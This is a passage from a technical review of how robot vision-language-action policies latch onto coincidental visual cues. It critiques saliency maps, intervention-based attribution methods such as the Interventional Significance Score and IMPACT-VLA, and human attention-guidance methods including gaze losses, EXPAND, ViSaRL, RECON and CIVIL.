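
A large drop in success does not prove that a policy relied on a coincidental cue. Moving the camera changes where every object appears in the image, and a policy trained from one viewpoint may never have learned to convert the new positions into arm movements. Separating the two changes combined in the last row of the table gives better evidence. For several policies, adding irrelevant objects made little difference, while moving the target lowered success considerably. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised where the target usually is.

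The clearest case is policies that seem to rely on the scene instead of the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed both the instruction and the goal from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task. The scene had probably been enough to identify the task during training, so the policies could learn the tasks with little use of the words.

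These policies appear to depend on their images, although some papers suggest they barely use them. *Embodied Interpretability* starts by observing that actions "follow a similar trend" even when the images are fully masked, and cites Fei and colleagues among others. But when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the third-person camera, three policies still completed 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the tasks using the wrist camera. *LA4VLA* (2026) also found that removing the image scattered a policy's movements, and that swapping in a different image could override the instruction.

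Both findings can be true if they measure different things. A blind policy that repeats the average reach will move in roughly the right direction but still miss the object. Overall, the evidence suggests that the policies depend heavily on their images but often on the wrong aspects of them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that success fell from over 90 per cent to zero under its own set of changes. It also describes policies that went through the grasping motion even after an irrelevant item had replaced the target.

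Training data can also make a coincidence impossible to detect. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, notes that LIBERO's simulator gives every object the same density, so weight is always proportional to volume. Xu made containers heavier without changing their size, as if they were full (one mug went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams), and signalled the change through the instruction or the image. Success rates fell. Three of the six policies changed their movements in response to the new wording or the altered pixels rather than the weight, and the other three lifted the heavier objects much as before.

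More recent policies are much more robust. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2 per cent success on the original tasks and 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. It reports 96.2 per cent when the robot starts in a different pose. In *RoboSeed* (2026), another policy scores 96.75 per cent on the original tasks and, without additional training, 80.03 per cent on LIBERO-Plus.

More varied training data helps in some cases. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent under new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with new starting poses. The training scenes varied in the same general ways as the test scenes, so the result is little evidence that varied data helps with a cue that nobody thought to vary.

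### Reading robot maps without testing them

A saliency map seems to offer a quick way to find the cue that made a robot fail. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses maps this way to compare two reward models, which are networks that score how well a robot is behaving. Both learned from rankings of robot videos. The conventional model maps an image directly to a score. RAPL, the paper's own model, uses the rankings to learn which visual features matter, then scores a video by its similarity to a good demonstration.

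In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push objects together into a goal region. The conventional model's heatmaps were bright on the arm and the background, while RAPL's were bright on the objects and the goal. Tian and colleagues concluded that the conventional model was biased towards irrelevant areas "that can induce spurious correlations", and offered this as an explanation for its poor results. With twice as many rankings, the conventional model's heatmaps shifted slightly towards the objects but stayed bright on the arm.

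The diagnosis is plausible, because the arm's position often accompanies progress even though the true reward in this task depends only on the objects. But the heatmaps show which image patches contribute most to the model's internal summary of the image, and a patch can contribute to that summary without affecting the score. Tian and colleagues report no test in which they changed only the arm or the background and measured how the reward changed.

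The closest test replaced the Franka arm used in training with a different one, a Kuka. If the conventional model relied much more on the arm than RAPL did, its scores should have worsened more. The correlation between its scores and the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.31, or 18 per cent, while RAPL's fell from 0.59 to 0.47, or 20 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the conventional model's correlation was already weak and had less room to fall, and the model may rely on the arm's position more than its appearance. Still, the result doesn't support the explanation suggested by the heatmaps. RAPL did produce much better policies, but possibly for other reasons, such as the way it compares whole videos.

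In *MaskVLA*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made Grad-CAM maps of OpenVLA-OFT. The maps were bright on logos on the robot's arm and on the edges of the workstation, but showed little on the images from the wrist cameras. They took this as confirmation that the policy depended too much on its main camera. They then hid the main camera's image at random during fine-tuning, and average success on four two-armed tasks rose from 63.0 to 79.8 per cent.

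The improvement is real, but it doesn't confirm that the saliency maps were right. Hiding part of the input at random often makes networks more robust, whatever they relied on before, so it might have helped even if the maps were wrong. Blacking out the main camera in the finished policy, as Fei and colleagues did with the third-person view, measures the policy's dependence on that camera much more directly. Changing only the logos would test whether the policy uses them.

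## Intervention tests on robot policies

Blacking out a camera shows whether a policy depends on that camera, but not which objects in the picture matter. An experimenter can find those objects by hiding smaller regions and recording how the policy's action changes. *Embodied Interpretability* turns such changes into a map, the Interventional Significance Score, and tests whether the maps predict how often a policy succeeds.

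### Scoring patches by the change in action

The procedure adapts the random masks of RISE to robot actions. At one moment in a recorded episode, the policy predicts an action $a^*$ from the unaltered camera images. The procedure then draws a random mask $m_k$, which labels each patch visible (1) or hidden (0), and replaces the hidden patches with a blurred copy of the image. The policy predicts a new action $\hat a_k$, and the procedure credits the squared change $\delta_k=\lVert \hat a_k-a^*\rVert^2$ in full to every hidden patch. After $N$ masks, the score of patch $i$ is

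$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\delta_k ,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a patch stays visible. Since about $N(1-p)$ of the masks hide any given patch, the score estimates the average squared change when patch $i$ is out of sight.

Suppose the kitchen image has four patches, showing the cup, the bowl, the counter and the wall, and each mask hides each patch with probability one half. The policy steers mostly by the bowl and partly by the cup. The counter and the wall have no effect, so the only things that matter are whether the cup is hidden and whether the bowl is hidden, which gives four equally likely cases.

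| Hidden | Shift of the gripper's target | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cup nor bowl | 0 cm | 0 |
| Cup only | 2 cm | 4 |
| Bowl only | 4 cm | 16 |
| Cup and bowl | 6 cm | 36 |

The bowl is hidden in the last two cases, so it scores $(16+36)/2=26$. The cup scores $(4+36)/2=20$. The counter and the wall each score 14, the average of all four cases.

The ranking is correct, but the counter and the wall score more than half as much as the bowl because their scores also count masks that hide them together with the cup or the bowl. Subtracting the overall average of 14 would leave 12 for the bowl, 6 for the cup and 0 for the other two. The paper omits this step because it does not change the ranking, but without it, a patch's brightness is a poor guide to its influence.

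The researchers used 100 masks per moment, drawn on a 7 by 7 grid. Each grid cell covers about five of the policy's own patches, so the maps are coarser than they look. The paper describes its setting of 0.3 as both the chance of keeping a patch and the share of patches masked, so it is unclear whether a typical mask hides 30 or 70 per cent of the image.

The squared change is a proxy for the shift in the policy's whole distribution over possible actions. The paper proves that the two are proportional if the distribution is normal with a fixed spread, but acknowledges that this fails when several different actions are reasonable. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, for example, a large change may mean only that it chose the other side. The score also doesn't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. *ActGaze* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains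 policies on the results of such interventions, instead measures how much the blur increases the error against the demonstrated action.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

To summarise a map in one number, the researchers divide each image into three kinds of region: the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio is the share of the top-scoring patches that lie in the third kind of region. If $H_k$ is the set of patches in the top $k$ per cent and $\Omega$ is the irrelevant region, the ratio for one image is

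$$\text{NMR}_k=\frac{|H_k\cap\Omega|}{|H_k|}.$$

In the four-patch example, the bowl and the wall are irrelevant. The top quarter of the patches contains only the bowl, which gives a ratio of 1. The top half contains the bowl and the cup, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

An appendix to the paper gives a different formula, dividing the total score in the irrelevant region by the total score of the image. This would mislead because the scores include the shared credit. If a policy uses only the cup and misses by 4 centimetres without it, the cup scores 16 and each other patch scores 8. The bowl and the wall then hold 16 of the 40 points, so the ratio is 40 per cent even though the policy ignores both. The main results avoid this problem by counting top-scoring pixels.

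For those results, the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks. They tested it on these tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds, or 5,125 trials. The policy succeeded in 59 per cent of trials on the trained tasks and 24 per cent on the new ones. Each combination of task and seed gave one data point, and across these 205 points the correlation between the ratio and the success rate was −0.77. This was for the top 10 per cent of the map, which gave the strongest correlation of five cut-offs between 1 and 20 per cent. The correlation was also negative at the other four, but somewhat weaker.

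The 205 points are not independent, because most tasks had nearly the same success rate with every seed. But even with 41 independent points, a correlation of −0.77 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.87 to −0.61, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Other reasons for the correlation

The researchers suggest that policies fail because they rely on irrelevant parts of the scene. But a difficult task could raise the ratio and lower success without one causing the other.

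Object size could have this effect. If the robot and the relevant objects fill half of the image, a map of random numbers has a ratio of about 0.5. If they fill a tenth, the ratio is about 0.9. Small objects are also harder to grasp, so tasks with small objects could have high ratios and low success even if the policy never used the background.

Unfamiliar scenes could also raise the ratio. A policy that has not learned a task may change its action erratically whenever any part of the image changes, which would raise the scores of irrelevant patches. The high ratio would then be a symptom of the policy's failure to learn the task.

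Tasks also differ greatly in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the background. The policy never succeeded on three of the tasks it had trained on (putting a ring on a peg, cups on a holder and shapes in a sorter), yet it succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on one new task, pulling a USB stick out of a computer. The three failed tasks demand precision, so a policy could fail at them even if it relied on the right objects.

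Comparing several policies on the same task would remove differences in objects and difficulty. A more direct test would be to change only the wall in the simulator and count how many more trials fail.

The ratio also depends on what someone judges irrelevant. The robot's arm always counts as relevant, so a policy that uses the image of the arm to copy its previous movement could have a ratio of zero. A policy that uses the brightness of the wall to correct for the lighting could have a high ratio, even though it works well under changing light. The simulator supplies the outlines of all objects, but with real cameras a segmentation model would have to find them, and its errors would affect the ratio. Anyone who can label the bowl as irrelevant already suspects that the policy relies on it, and could test this by moving the bowl.

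### The comparison with attention weights

The researchers also tested whether their maps are more faithful than maps of attention weights. In 1,000 episodes, they altered only the irrelevant regions, by adding texture, warping the image or blurring random blocks. They correlated how much each map changed with how much the policy's action changed. The three correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for the Interventional Significance Score, and 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention weights.

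This test favours the new score because its standard of correctness is change in the action, which is also what the score measures. The blurred blocks also come from the same kind of random mask used to produce the score. Agreement still isn't guaranteed, because a policy's action can change while the policy remains sensitive to the same patches. Even a map that changes with the action could mark the wrong object.

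The attention maps were also at a disadvantage because they came from the last layer of the image encoder, which processes the pictures before the policy combines them with the instruction or computes an action. Attention from the layers that produce the action would have been a fairer comparison.

### The cost of testing many patches

One prediction by $\pi_{0.5}$ took 0.079 seconds. Computing a map with 100 masks took 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long, and the time grew in proportion to the number of masks. In the researchers' trials, the robot chose new actions every 0.4 seconds, so it would make about 13 decisions while one map was computed. The paper therefore recommends the method for checking recorded episodes, not for monitoring a robot at work.

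Testing the 768 patches one at a time would take about 40 seconds at the same speed. It would also miss redundant cues, which show up only when the experimenter hides them together, and 768 patches form

$$\frac{768\times 767}{2}=294{,}528$$

pairs. Testing every pair would take more than four hours for a single moment of a single episode, and some cues may have more than one backup.

If each random mask hides 30 per cent of the cells, about nine masks in 100 will hide any given pair. In the four-patch example, suppose the target moves 6 centimetres only when the cup and the bowl are both hidden. The cup and the bowl then score 18 each, and the counter and the wall score 9 each. The map correctly marks both objects, but it would rank the patches the same way for a policy that needs both. To tell these policies apart, an experimenter has to hide each object alone and then both together.

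Intervening on objects instead of patches makes it practical to test pairs. Ten objects form 45 pairs, so testing every object and every pair takes 55 interventions, or about three seconds. This requires a list of the objects that might matter, and diffuse cues such as lighting are easy to omit.

### Following an intervention through the task

All of these scores describe the next action in a recorded scene, but a working robot's later actions may correct an error or make it worse.

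*IMPACT-VLA* measures the outcome of the whole task. It starts from a successful run of OpenVLA-OFT and divides the run into three to six phases at points where the robot's motion changes markedly. The policy has four inputs: an external camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. One input during one phase forms a block, so a run with five phases has 20 blocks. The test removes a block by replacing that input with an average image, an average state or an empty instruction during that phase, then reruns the task from the same starting position. The policy continues from whatever situation its altered actions produce, and the run counts as a success or a failure.

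Because one block can compensate for the loss of another, each block's contribution is measured by its Shapley value, estimated from 128 random orders of restoring the blocks. With 20 blocks, this takes $128\times 21=2{,}688$ runs of one task. Trying every combination of blocks would take more than a million runs.

In 25 of the 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed between phases. In a group of tasks about spatial relations, for example, the wrist camera mattered most early and the robot's own state became more important later. A single ranking for the whole task would not show this change.

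The researchers then removed the highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success, where a larger loss means a better ranking. The whole-task ranking scored 0.810, a ranking by the immediate change in action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. This test also resembles the whole-task method, which uses the same substitutes and outcome, but that is less of a problem here because engineers want to predict task success. A simpler method, which removes one block at a time and re-runs the task, scored 0.780, which is not clearly different from the full method's score. So most of the improvement on this test seems to come from following the task to its end, and little from the Shapley calculation.

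Re-running the task also showed that some blocks compensate for others over time. Among 1,046 pairs of blocks that seemed to substitute for each other, the later block raised the success rate by 2.5 percentage points when the earlier one was intact and by 8.2 points when it was missing. The researchers selected the pairs for this pattern, so the difference is probably exaggerated. New runs on 38 of the stronger pairs still showed substitution on average, though not reliably for each pair.

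In some substitutable pairs, losing the earlier block pushed the gripper off its usual path. In 62.5 per cent of these cases, the later block helped the robot complete the task without bringing the gripper back to that path. A measure of how far the actions had changed would have counted these recoveries as serious disruptions.

*IMPACT-VLA* replaces whole images, so it cannot show whether a policy relies on the cup or the bowl. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid particular objects throughout a task. Painting over the target object with background lowered the average success of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 76 percentage points and that of OpenVLA-OFT by 60. The original OpenVLA lost 48 points in this test, but 69 when the robot was hidden instead.

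Masking the background lowered the average success of every policy, even though the target was still visible. This is more worrying than failing to find a target that has been hidden, which is not a fault. Some of the loss may occur because the masked images look strange, as in any removal test, so the result does not show how the policies would cope with a different but ordinary room.

### Interventions inside the policy

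Researchers can also alter a policy's activations, the intermediate numbers its network computes, instead of the image. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded activations while a policy carried out one task, then inserted them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes. Another policy, SmolVLA, did so in only 52.1 per cent of its episodes.

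They repeated the experiment with $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot arm. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the insertion. When they moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies store movements tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why small changes to a scene make the policies fail. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because in $\pi_{0.5}$ they overwrote the last two of the 18 layers that produce the action, which leaves almost no computation that could respond to the new scene. Even an ideal cup policy would probably fail this test, since by that stage it has already converted the cup's position into a movement. When these layers were not overwritten, the real arm went to the object's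 new position, so the intact policy was using the image.

Other experiments switch off one feature at a time. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They looked for features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp. Switching off the five best candidates in OpenVLA, one at a time, reduced the success rate from 68.0 to 48.8 per cent on average, while switching off random features had almost no effect.

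In the part of $\pi_{0.5}$ that processes images and language, switching off any one group of features lowered success by no more than 2.8 percentage points on average. In the part that generates actions, switching off a single top-ranked feature usually reduced success to nearly zero. Jin and colleagues interpret the large drops as broad sensitivity, since features selected for one task affected other tasks just as much.

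Removing a feature that a policy uses may have no effect if other features can replace it. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no impact in 28 to 92 per cent of the concept and task combinations they tested, and they suggest that policies spread each concept over several features. Redundant cues are therefore a problem inside the network as well as in the image.

Shi and colleagues blocked whole routes through the network rather than single features. When they stopped the action-generating part of $\pi_{0.5}$ from reading the image, success fell to between 0 and 4 per cent on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. Stopping it from reading the instruction left success above 96 per cent on three groups but reduced it from 93.5 to 39.0 per cent on the fourth, which contains the longest tasks. These experiments show which routes a policy needs, but not which object in the image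 the information came from.

### When one-step and whole-task tests disagree

In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) applied both kinds of test to the same maps. They compared their method, which weights attention by gradients, with plain attention from the layers that feed the action. They ran the policy Evo-1, a small vision-language-action model, on the 50 simulated tasks in the Meta-World benchmark. For whole tasks, the table gives the better of two versions of the attention map.

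| Patches hidden, highest-scoring first | Attention map | GRAF-VLA map | Random patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%: change in the next actions (higher is better) | 15.12 | 14.75 | |
| 40%: change in the next actions (higher is better) | 19.03 | 18.05 | |
| 10%: task success (lower is better) | 35.4% | 18.8% | 65.8% |
| 30%: task success (lower is better) | 17.0% | 6.6% | 49.2% |

The attention map was slightly better at finding patches that change the next actions, but the GRAF-VLA map was much better at finding patches that the policy needs to complete the task. A large change in action may do little harm while the arm is moving through open space, but a small one during a grasp can make the robot lose the object.

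Part of the gap may come from tuning. Agrawal and colleagues tuned their own method on whole-task results, using separate trials, but left the attention method at its published settings. The result also did not carry over fully to LIBERO, where hiding the top 10 per cent of patches left a success rate of 59.5 per cent when the GRAF-VLA map ranked the patches and 41.5 per cent when the attention map did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the second camera in LIBERO lets the policy make up for missing patches.

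Whole-task success rates can also fail to show changes in how a robot moves. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average but still succeeded in all 30 trials. On another task, a different feature added 7.2 centimetres, and all 20 trials succeeded. The extra height could matter in a kitchen with a low shelf.

Success or failure is also a crude measurement, so an experimenter needs about 60 runs under each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in success from 90 to 70 per cent. A one-step test gives a distance in centimetres for every image, so a few dozen images can show that the gripper's target follows the bowl.

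For the kitchen robot, an engineer could first photograph the counter with the bowl in several positions, leaving the cup and arm in place, and compare the actions the policy predicts from each photo. If the predicted movement changes with the bowl's position, the policy depends on the bowl at that moment. The robot might still reach the cup, because the cup could come into the wrist camera's view on the way and the policy could then correct the arm's course. The engineer could only find out whether the robot reaches the cup by running the whole task with the bowl in each of those positions.

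## Trials of human feedback on where a robot should look

Suppose the engineer's tests show that the kitchen policy follows the bowl. One remedy is to record more demonstrations with the bowl in other places. Another is attention guidance, which trains a model with human marks, gaze or similar signals indicating which parts of its input matter. Here, the person who gave the demonstrations would indicate that the robot should attend to the cup.

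A demonstration shows what to do but not why, so the same recordings can fit both the cup policy and the bowl policy. The demonstrator usually knows the reason, so asking for this guidance directly should take less data than adding demonstrations until only the right explanation fits. In their review of robot representations, Bobu, Peng and colleagues argue more generally that robots should learn from people which features of the world matter, as well as how to do the task. Dai and colleagues apply this argument to imitation learning by asking teachers to convey why they act as well as what they do.

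We can estimate how many demonstrations a person's answer might save. The earlier calculation for a robot with three cameras assumed 768 patches with 100 random cues each, or 76,800 cues. If a person marks a cup that covers six patches, 600 cues remain, a reduction by a factor of 128, or $2^7$. Each demonstration halves the number of random cues that still fit, so the mark rules out as many as seven demonstrations would. This saving is modest, because seven more demonstrations of picking up a cup would not take long. A single mark could help much more with systematic coincidences like the bowl, which more demonstrations of the same kind cannot rule out.

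The claim that demonstrators know their reasons is the weakest part of the argument. Dai and colleagues note that some details of a task, such as subconscious visual cues, are hard to put into words. A mark also shows only where to look, not whether the cup's position, colour or shape should determine the action.

### Penalising gradients and blurring the background

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a direct way of using marks in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). A person supplies a mask $A$, which is 1 on the irrelevant parts of an input and 0 elsewhere, and training penalises the model's gradient on the irrelevant parts. They designed the method for classifiers. For a policy with a single output, the equivalent loss is

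$$\mathcal L=\big(\pi(x)-u\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\Big(A_i\,\frac{\partial \pi(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 ,$$

where $u$ is the demonstrated action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the kitchen, every blend $a\,c+(1-a)(b+10)$ of the cup and bowl policies fits the demonstrations, so the first term is zero for any $a$. If the person marks the bowl as irrelevant, the second term is $\lambda(1-a)^2$, which is zero only for $a=1$. The penalty therefore selects the cup policy, even though the cup and bowl stay the same distance apart in every demonstration.

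A real network's output may stay the same under tiny changes to any training image but still change when the bowl moves 10 centimetres. The penalty also enforces the person's mistakes. Few people would mark a bare wall as relevant, so the penalty would stop a robot from using the wall's brightness to correct for the lighting.

Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use large changes instead of gradients. Their agents learn from reward and from a trainer, who watches replays, labels actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the objects that matter. The method, called EXPAND, makes several copies of each labelled frame, blurs everything outside the boxes by different amounts, and adds the loss

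$$L_I=\frac1g\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big| .$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's q-value for action $a$ in state $s$, $f_i(s)$ is one of the $g$ blurred copies, and $\mathcal A$ is the set of possible actions. The loss is zero if blurring the background never changes the agent's q-values. The agent also applies the trainer's good or bad label to the blurred copies.

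This loss would penalize the bowl policy, because blurring the bowl would change that policy's output. But it would not rule out a policy that follows the bowl when the bowl is sharp and the cup when the bowl is blurred, because both objects indicate the same target in every demonstration. Such a policy is more complicated than the cup policy, so training may rarely produce it.

Most tests of EXPAND replaced the human trainer with a previously trained agent that labelled actions good or bad and hand-written rules that drew the boxes. The tasks were a simple taxi game and four Atari games, with five training runs for each method. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND learned to play almost perfectly with about 35 per cent fewer samples than methods that used only the good and bad labels. In the driving game Enduro, it needed 80,000 samples to reach a score that took one of those methods 120,000.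 In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same method without boxes.

People trained agents only in Enduro, with three runs per method of at most 30 minutes each. An object detector had already outlined the cars and lanes, so the trainers mainly had to deselect the irrelevant ones. Agents trained with boxes did clearly better than those trained with labels alone.

Guan and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the agent's attention heatmap and the trainer's boxes. With this loss, the agents failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. The researchers suggest that matching the heatmap may have conflicted with earning reward. So the same boxes can help or harm learning, depending on how training uses them.

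### Matching activations to gaze

An eye tracker can record what a demonstrator looks at without asking for any marks. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, use these recordings to train convolutional networks. They combine the activations of the last convolutional layer into a single map $f'$, scaled to add up to 1, and compare it with a heatmap $g$ of the person's gaze:

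$$\mathrm{CGL}(g,f')=\sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,\log\frac{g_{ij}}{f'_{ij}} .$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of this coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) and the ordinary imitation loss. The agent does not need gaze data when it plays.

The loss penalises a network more for missing a place where the person looked than for spreading activity too widely. Saran and colleagues describe it as penalising only the first, but activity elsewhere also raises the loss because the activations add up to 1. Suppose the gaze is split evenly between two of four cells. A map with the same split has a loss of 0, and a uniform map has a loss of 0.69. A map with 97 per cent of its activity on one of the two cells and 1 per cent on each of the other three has a loss of 1.62.

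Four people provided the demonstrations by playing 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player acted, so players had time to look at everything they needed. With 15 minutes of play per game, the guided agents beat plain imitation in 19 of the 20 games, by 95 per cent on average. More than half of that average comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score rose from 100 to 1,200.

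Saran and colleagues then wrote the previous action on the game frames, as de Haan and colleagues had done, to induce the agents to copy it. Guided training now beat plain imitation by 571 per cent on average, but nearly all of this figure comes from one game, Hero. Plain imitation had scored 13,255 in Hero on ordinary frames, but only 109.7 on frames showing the previous action, where guided training scored 10,038. The 109.7 had a standard error of 97.8, so it was barely distinguishable from zero and a percentage based on it means little. The averages below are calculated from the published scores, and the right-hand column leaves out Breakout, where plain imitation scored exactly zero.

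| Advantage of guided training over plain imitation | Ordinary frames | Frames with written actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95% | 571% |
| Mean without the most extreme game | 42% | 100% |
| Median | 47% | 49% |

In Hero, guidance preserved most of the agent's ability to play. But the written actions hardly changed the median advantage of guidance across games, which suggests that guidance does not generally protect agents against them. The written actions reduced scores by an average of 48 per cent for plain imitation and 34 per cent for guided training. Guided agents lost a smaller share of their score than plain imitators in 11 games and a larger share in eight.

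*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) later found almost no benefit from CGL. The team recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play in 15 games, not including Hero. They trained eight agents for each method and game, and averaged each agent's score over 100 random seeds. With written actions, CGL scored 0.8 per cent above plain imitation on average. In Alien, a game included in both studies, CGL raised plain imitation's score from 73 to 439 in the earlier study but lowered it from 1,002 to 917 in the later one. Much of the original gain may therefore reflect weak baselines, although the developers of a rival method ran the later test.

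Their own method, GABRIL, uses the squared difference between the activation map $\phi(o)$ for an image $o$ and the gaze mask $g$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}+\frac{\lambda}{M}\,\lVert \phi(o)-g\rVert^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the number of pixels in the mask. The mask combines the gaze in the current frame with weaker traces from the frames before and after it. People remember what they have just seen, and they often look at an object shortly before it becomes important.

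GABRIL beat plain imitation by 13.0 per cent (median 8.8) on ordinary frames and by 27.1 per cent (median 21.5) on frames with written actions, which are a coincidental cue. Unlike CGL's, its median advantage grew when the cue was present. This is better evidence that gaze can counteract such a cue, though the gain is far smaller than 571 per cent.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested GABRIL in a driving simulator, with 20 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. The driving score rose by 8.2 per cent on routes from the demonstrations and by 8.5 per cent on new ones. They trained only one model per method, so some of these gains may be variation between training runs.

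The GABRIL paper includes a proof that a policy will ignore coincidental cues if those cues don't affect the expert's gaze and the network's image features can be recovered from the gaze alone. The paper acknowledges that neither condition holds in practice, because experts get distracted and a policy needs to know more than where someone looked. It also says that GABRIL isn't designed to stop a policy from copying past actions inferred from successive frames, a problem of timing that gaze locations don't capture.

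### Predicted saliency as an input

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) gives the policy human saliency as an additional input. A person clicks on the important parts of a few frames, and a network learns from these clicks to predict saliency maps for the other frames. A transformer then learns to reconstruct images and saliency maps from only a quarter of their patches. The policy acts on the transformer's summary of both the image and the predicted map, so it still needs the saliency predictor after training.

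They first tested the approach on four simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with three training runs per condition.

| Network | Input | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | image | 46% |
| Convolutional | saliency map only | 5% |
| Convolutional | image masked by the saliency map | 36% |
| Convolutional | image plus saliency map | 58% |
| Transformer | image | 48% |
| Transformer | image, with saliency maps in pretraining only | 57% |
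| Transformer | image plus saliency map | 65% |

The policy performed worse with images masked by the saliency map than with full images. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has trouble telling similar masked images apart. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that human marks cover everything a policy needs.

ViSaRL was also tested on a real Kinova arm that picked up and moved objects on a table. For each of four tasks, the robot learned from ten demonstrations and ten marked frames. It succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, compared with 14 of 40 without saliency. The largest gain came from putting an apple in a bowl, where successes rose from one in ten to six in ten. The overall difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but ten trials per task are too few to conclude much about any single task.

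The benefit did not carry over to Atari games. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison, imitation with saliency as an added input channel scored 11.8 per cent lower than plain imitation on ordinary frames and 1.4 per cent lower on frames with actions written on them.

### Markers on the objects

A teacher can also attach a tracking device to an object before demonstrating a task. Ramirez Sanchez, Nemlekar and colleagues (2024), in *RECON*, use small Bluetooth beacons that report their positions. A feature network $f$ compresses the robot's state $x$ and the image $y$ into a short summary $\phi$. The policy $\pi$ has to produce the demonstrated action $u$ from this summary and the robot's state, and another network, $h$, has to recover the beacon reading $m$ from the summary:

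$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\big[\log \pi(u\mid x,\phi)+\log h(m\mid \phi)\big],\qquad \phi=f(x,y).$$

The robot does not need the beacon after training.

On the kitchen demonstrations alone, this loss would not make the network look at the cup rather than the bowl. A beacon on the cup gives the cup's position but does not show which object in the image is there. Because the cup is always 10 centimetres to the right of the bowl, the network can work out the cup's position by looking at the bowl.

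RECON can get around this with "play data", images and beacon readings recorded without a demonstration. The researchers introduced play data because beacon readings barely change while an object stands still. If someone moves the bowl during the recording, the play data also break the coincidence.

In the real-robot test, an expert used a joystick to teach a UR5 arm to put toast on a blue plate while a red bowl stood elsewhere on the table. The researchers repeated the process three times and tested each policy on 20 arrangements of the plate and bowl. After four demonstrations, plain imitation still used the positions of both objects and often put the toast in the wrong place, while RECON with play data placed it accurately. To collect the play data, the teacher left the beacon on the plate and moved the bowl around for four seconds, which gave 40 images. Some of the improvement may therefore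 come from showing the robot a moving bowl, although the robot could learn from those images only because the beacon kept providing the plate's position.

In CIVIL, Dai and colleagues combine printed markers with spoken prompts such as "pick up the cup". Software finds the objects that the teacher has marked or mentioned and blacks out the rest of each image. The policy first learns from these masked images $y'$. A second encoder, $\tilde f$, then learns to extract the same features from the full images:

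$$\mathcal L_{\text{causal}}=\sum\big\lVert f(x,y')-\tilde f(x,y)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Masking keeps the bowl out of the first stage, but it returns in the second. If the bowl always stands beside the cup, the second encoder can reproduce the cup's features from the bowl. Dai and colleagues describe play data as optional, but images that show the objects apart seem essential when the two otherwise always appear together.

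The simulated trials of CIVIL used 10 to 120 demonstrations, with ten training runs and 100 test scenes per run. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block. The demonstrations placed the block on the left or right of the table, while the tests also placed it in the middle. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle, whereas every other method succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The gap was smaller in the familiar positions, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time and the others more than 50 per cent.

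CIVIL also trained on an equal amount of play data from random scenes, and only one of the five methods it was compared with used those images. If the images showed blocks in the middle of the table, they could explain part of the gap. Another task used no play data, so it avoids this problem. CIVIL learned from 40 demonstrations to open a drawer if a light was on and move a sliding door if it was off. Methods that used general-purpose image features were worse at detecting the light.

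Dai and colleagues also had users train a real Franka arm. They report that the arm performed better with CIVIL than with other methods when teachers spent equal time on demonstrations. For a coffee-making task, users needed less than 15 seconds to attach the markers.

### Moving objects to show what matters

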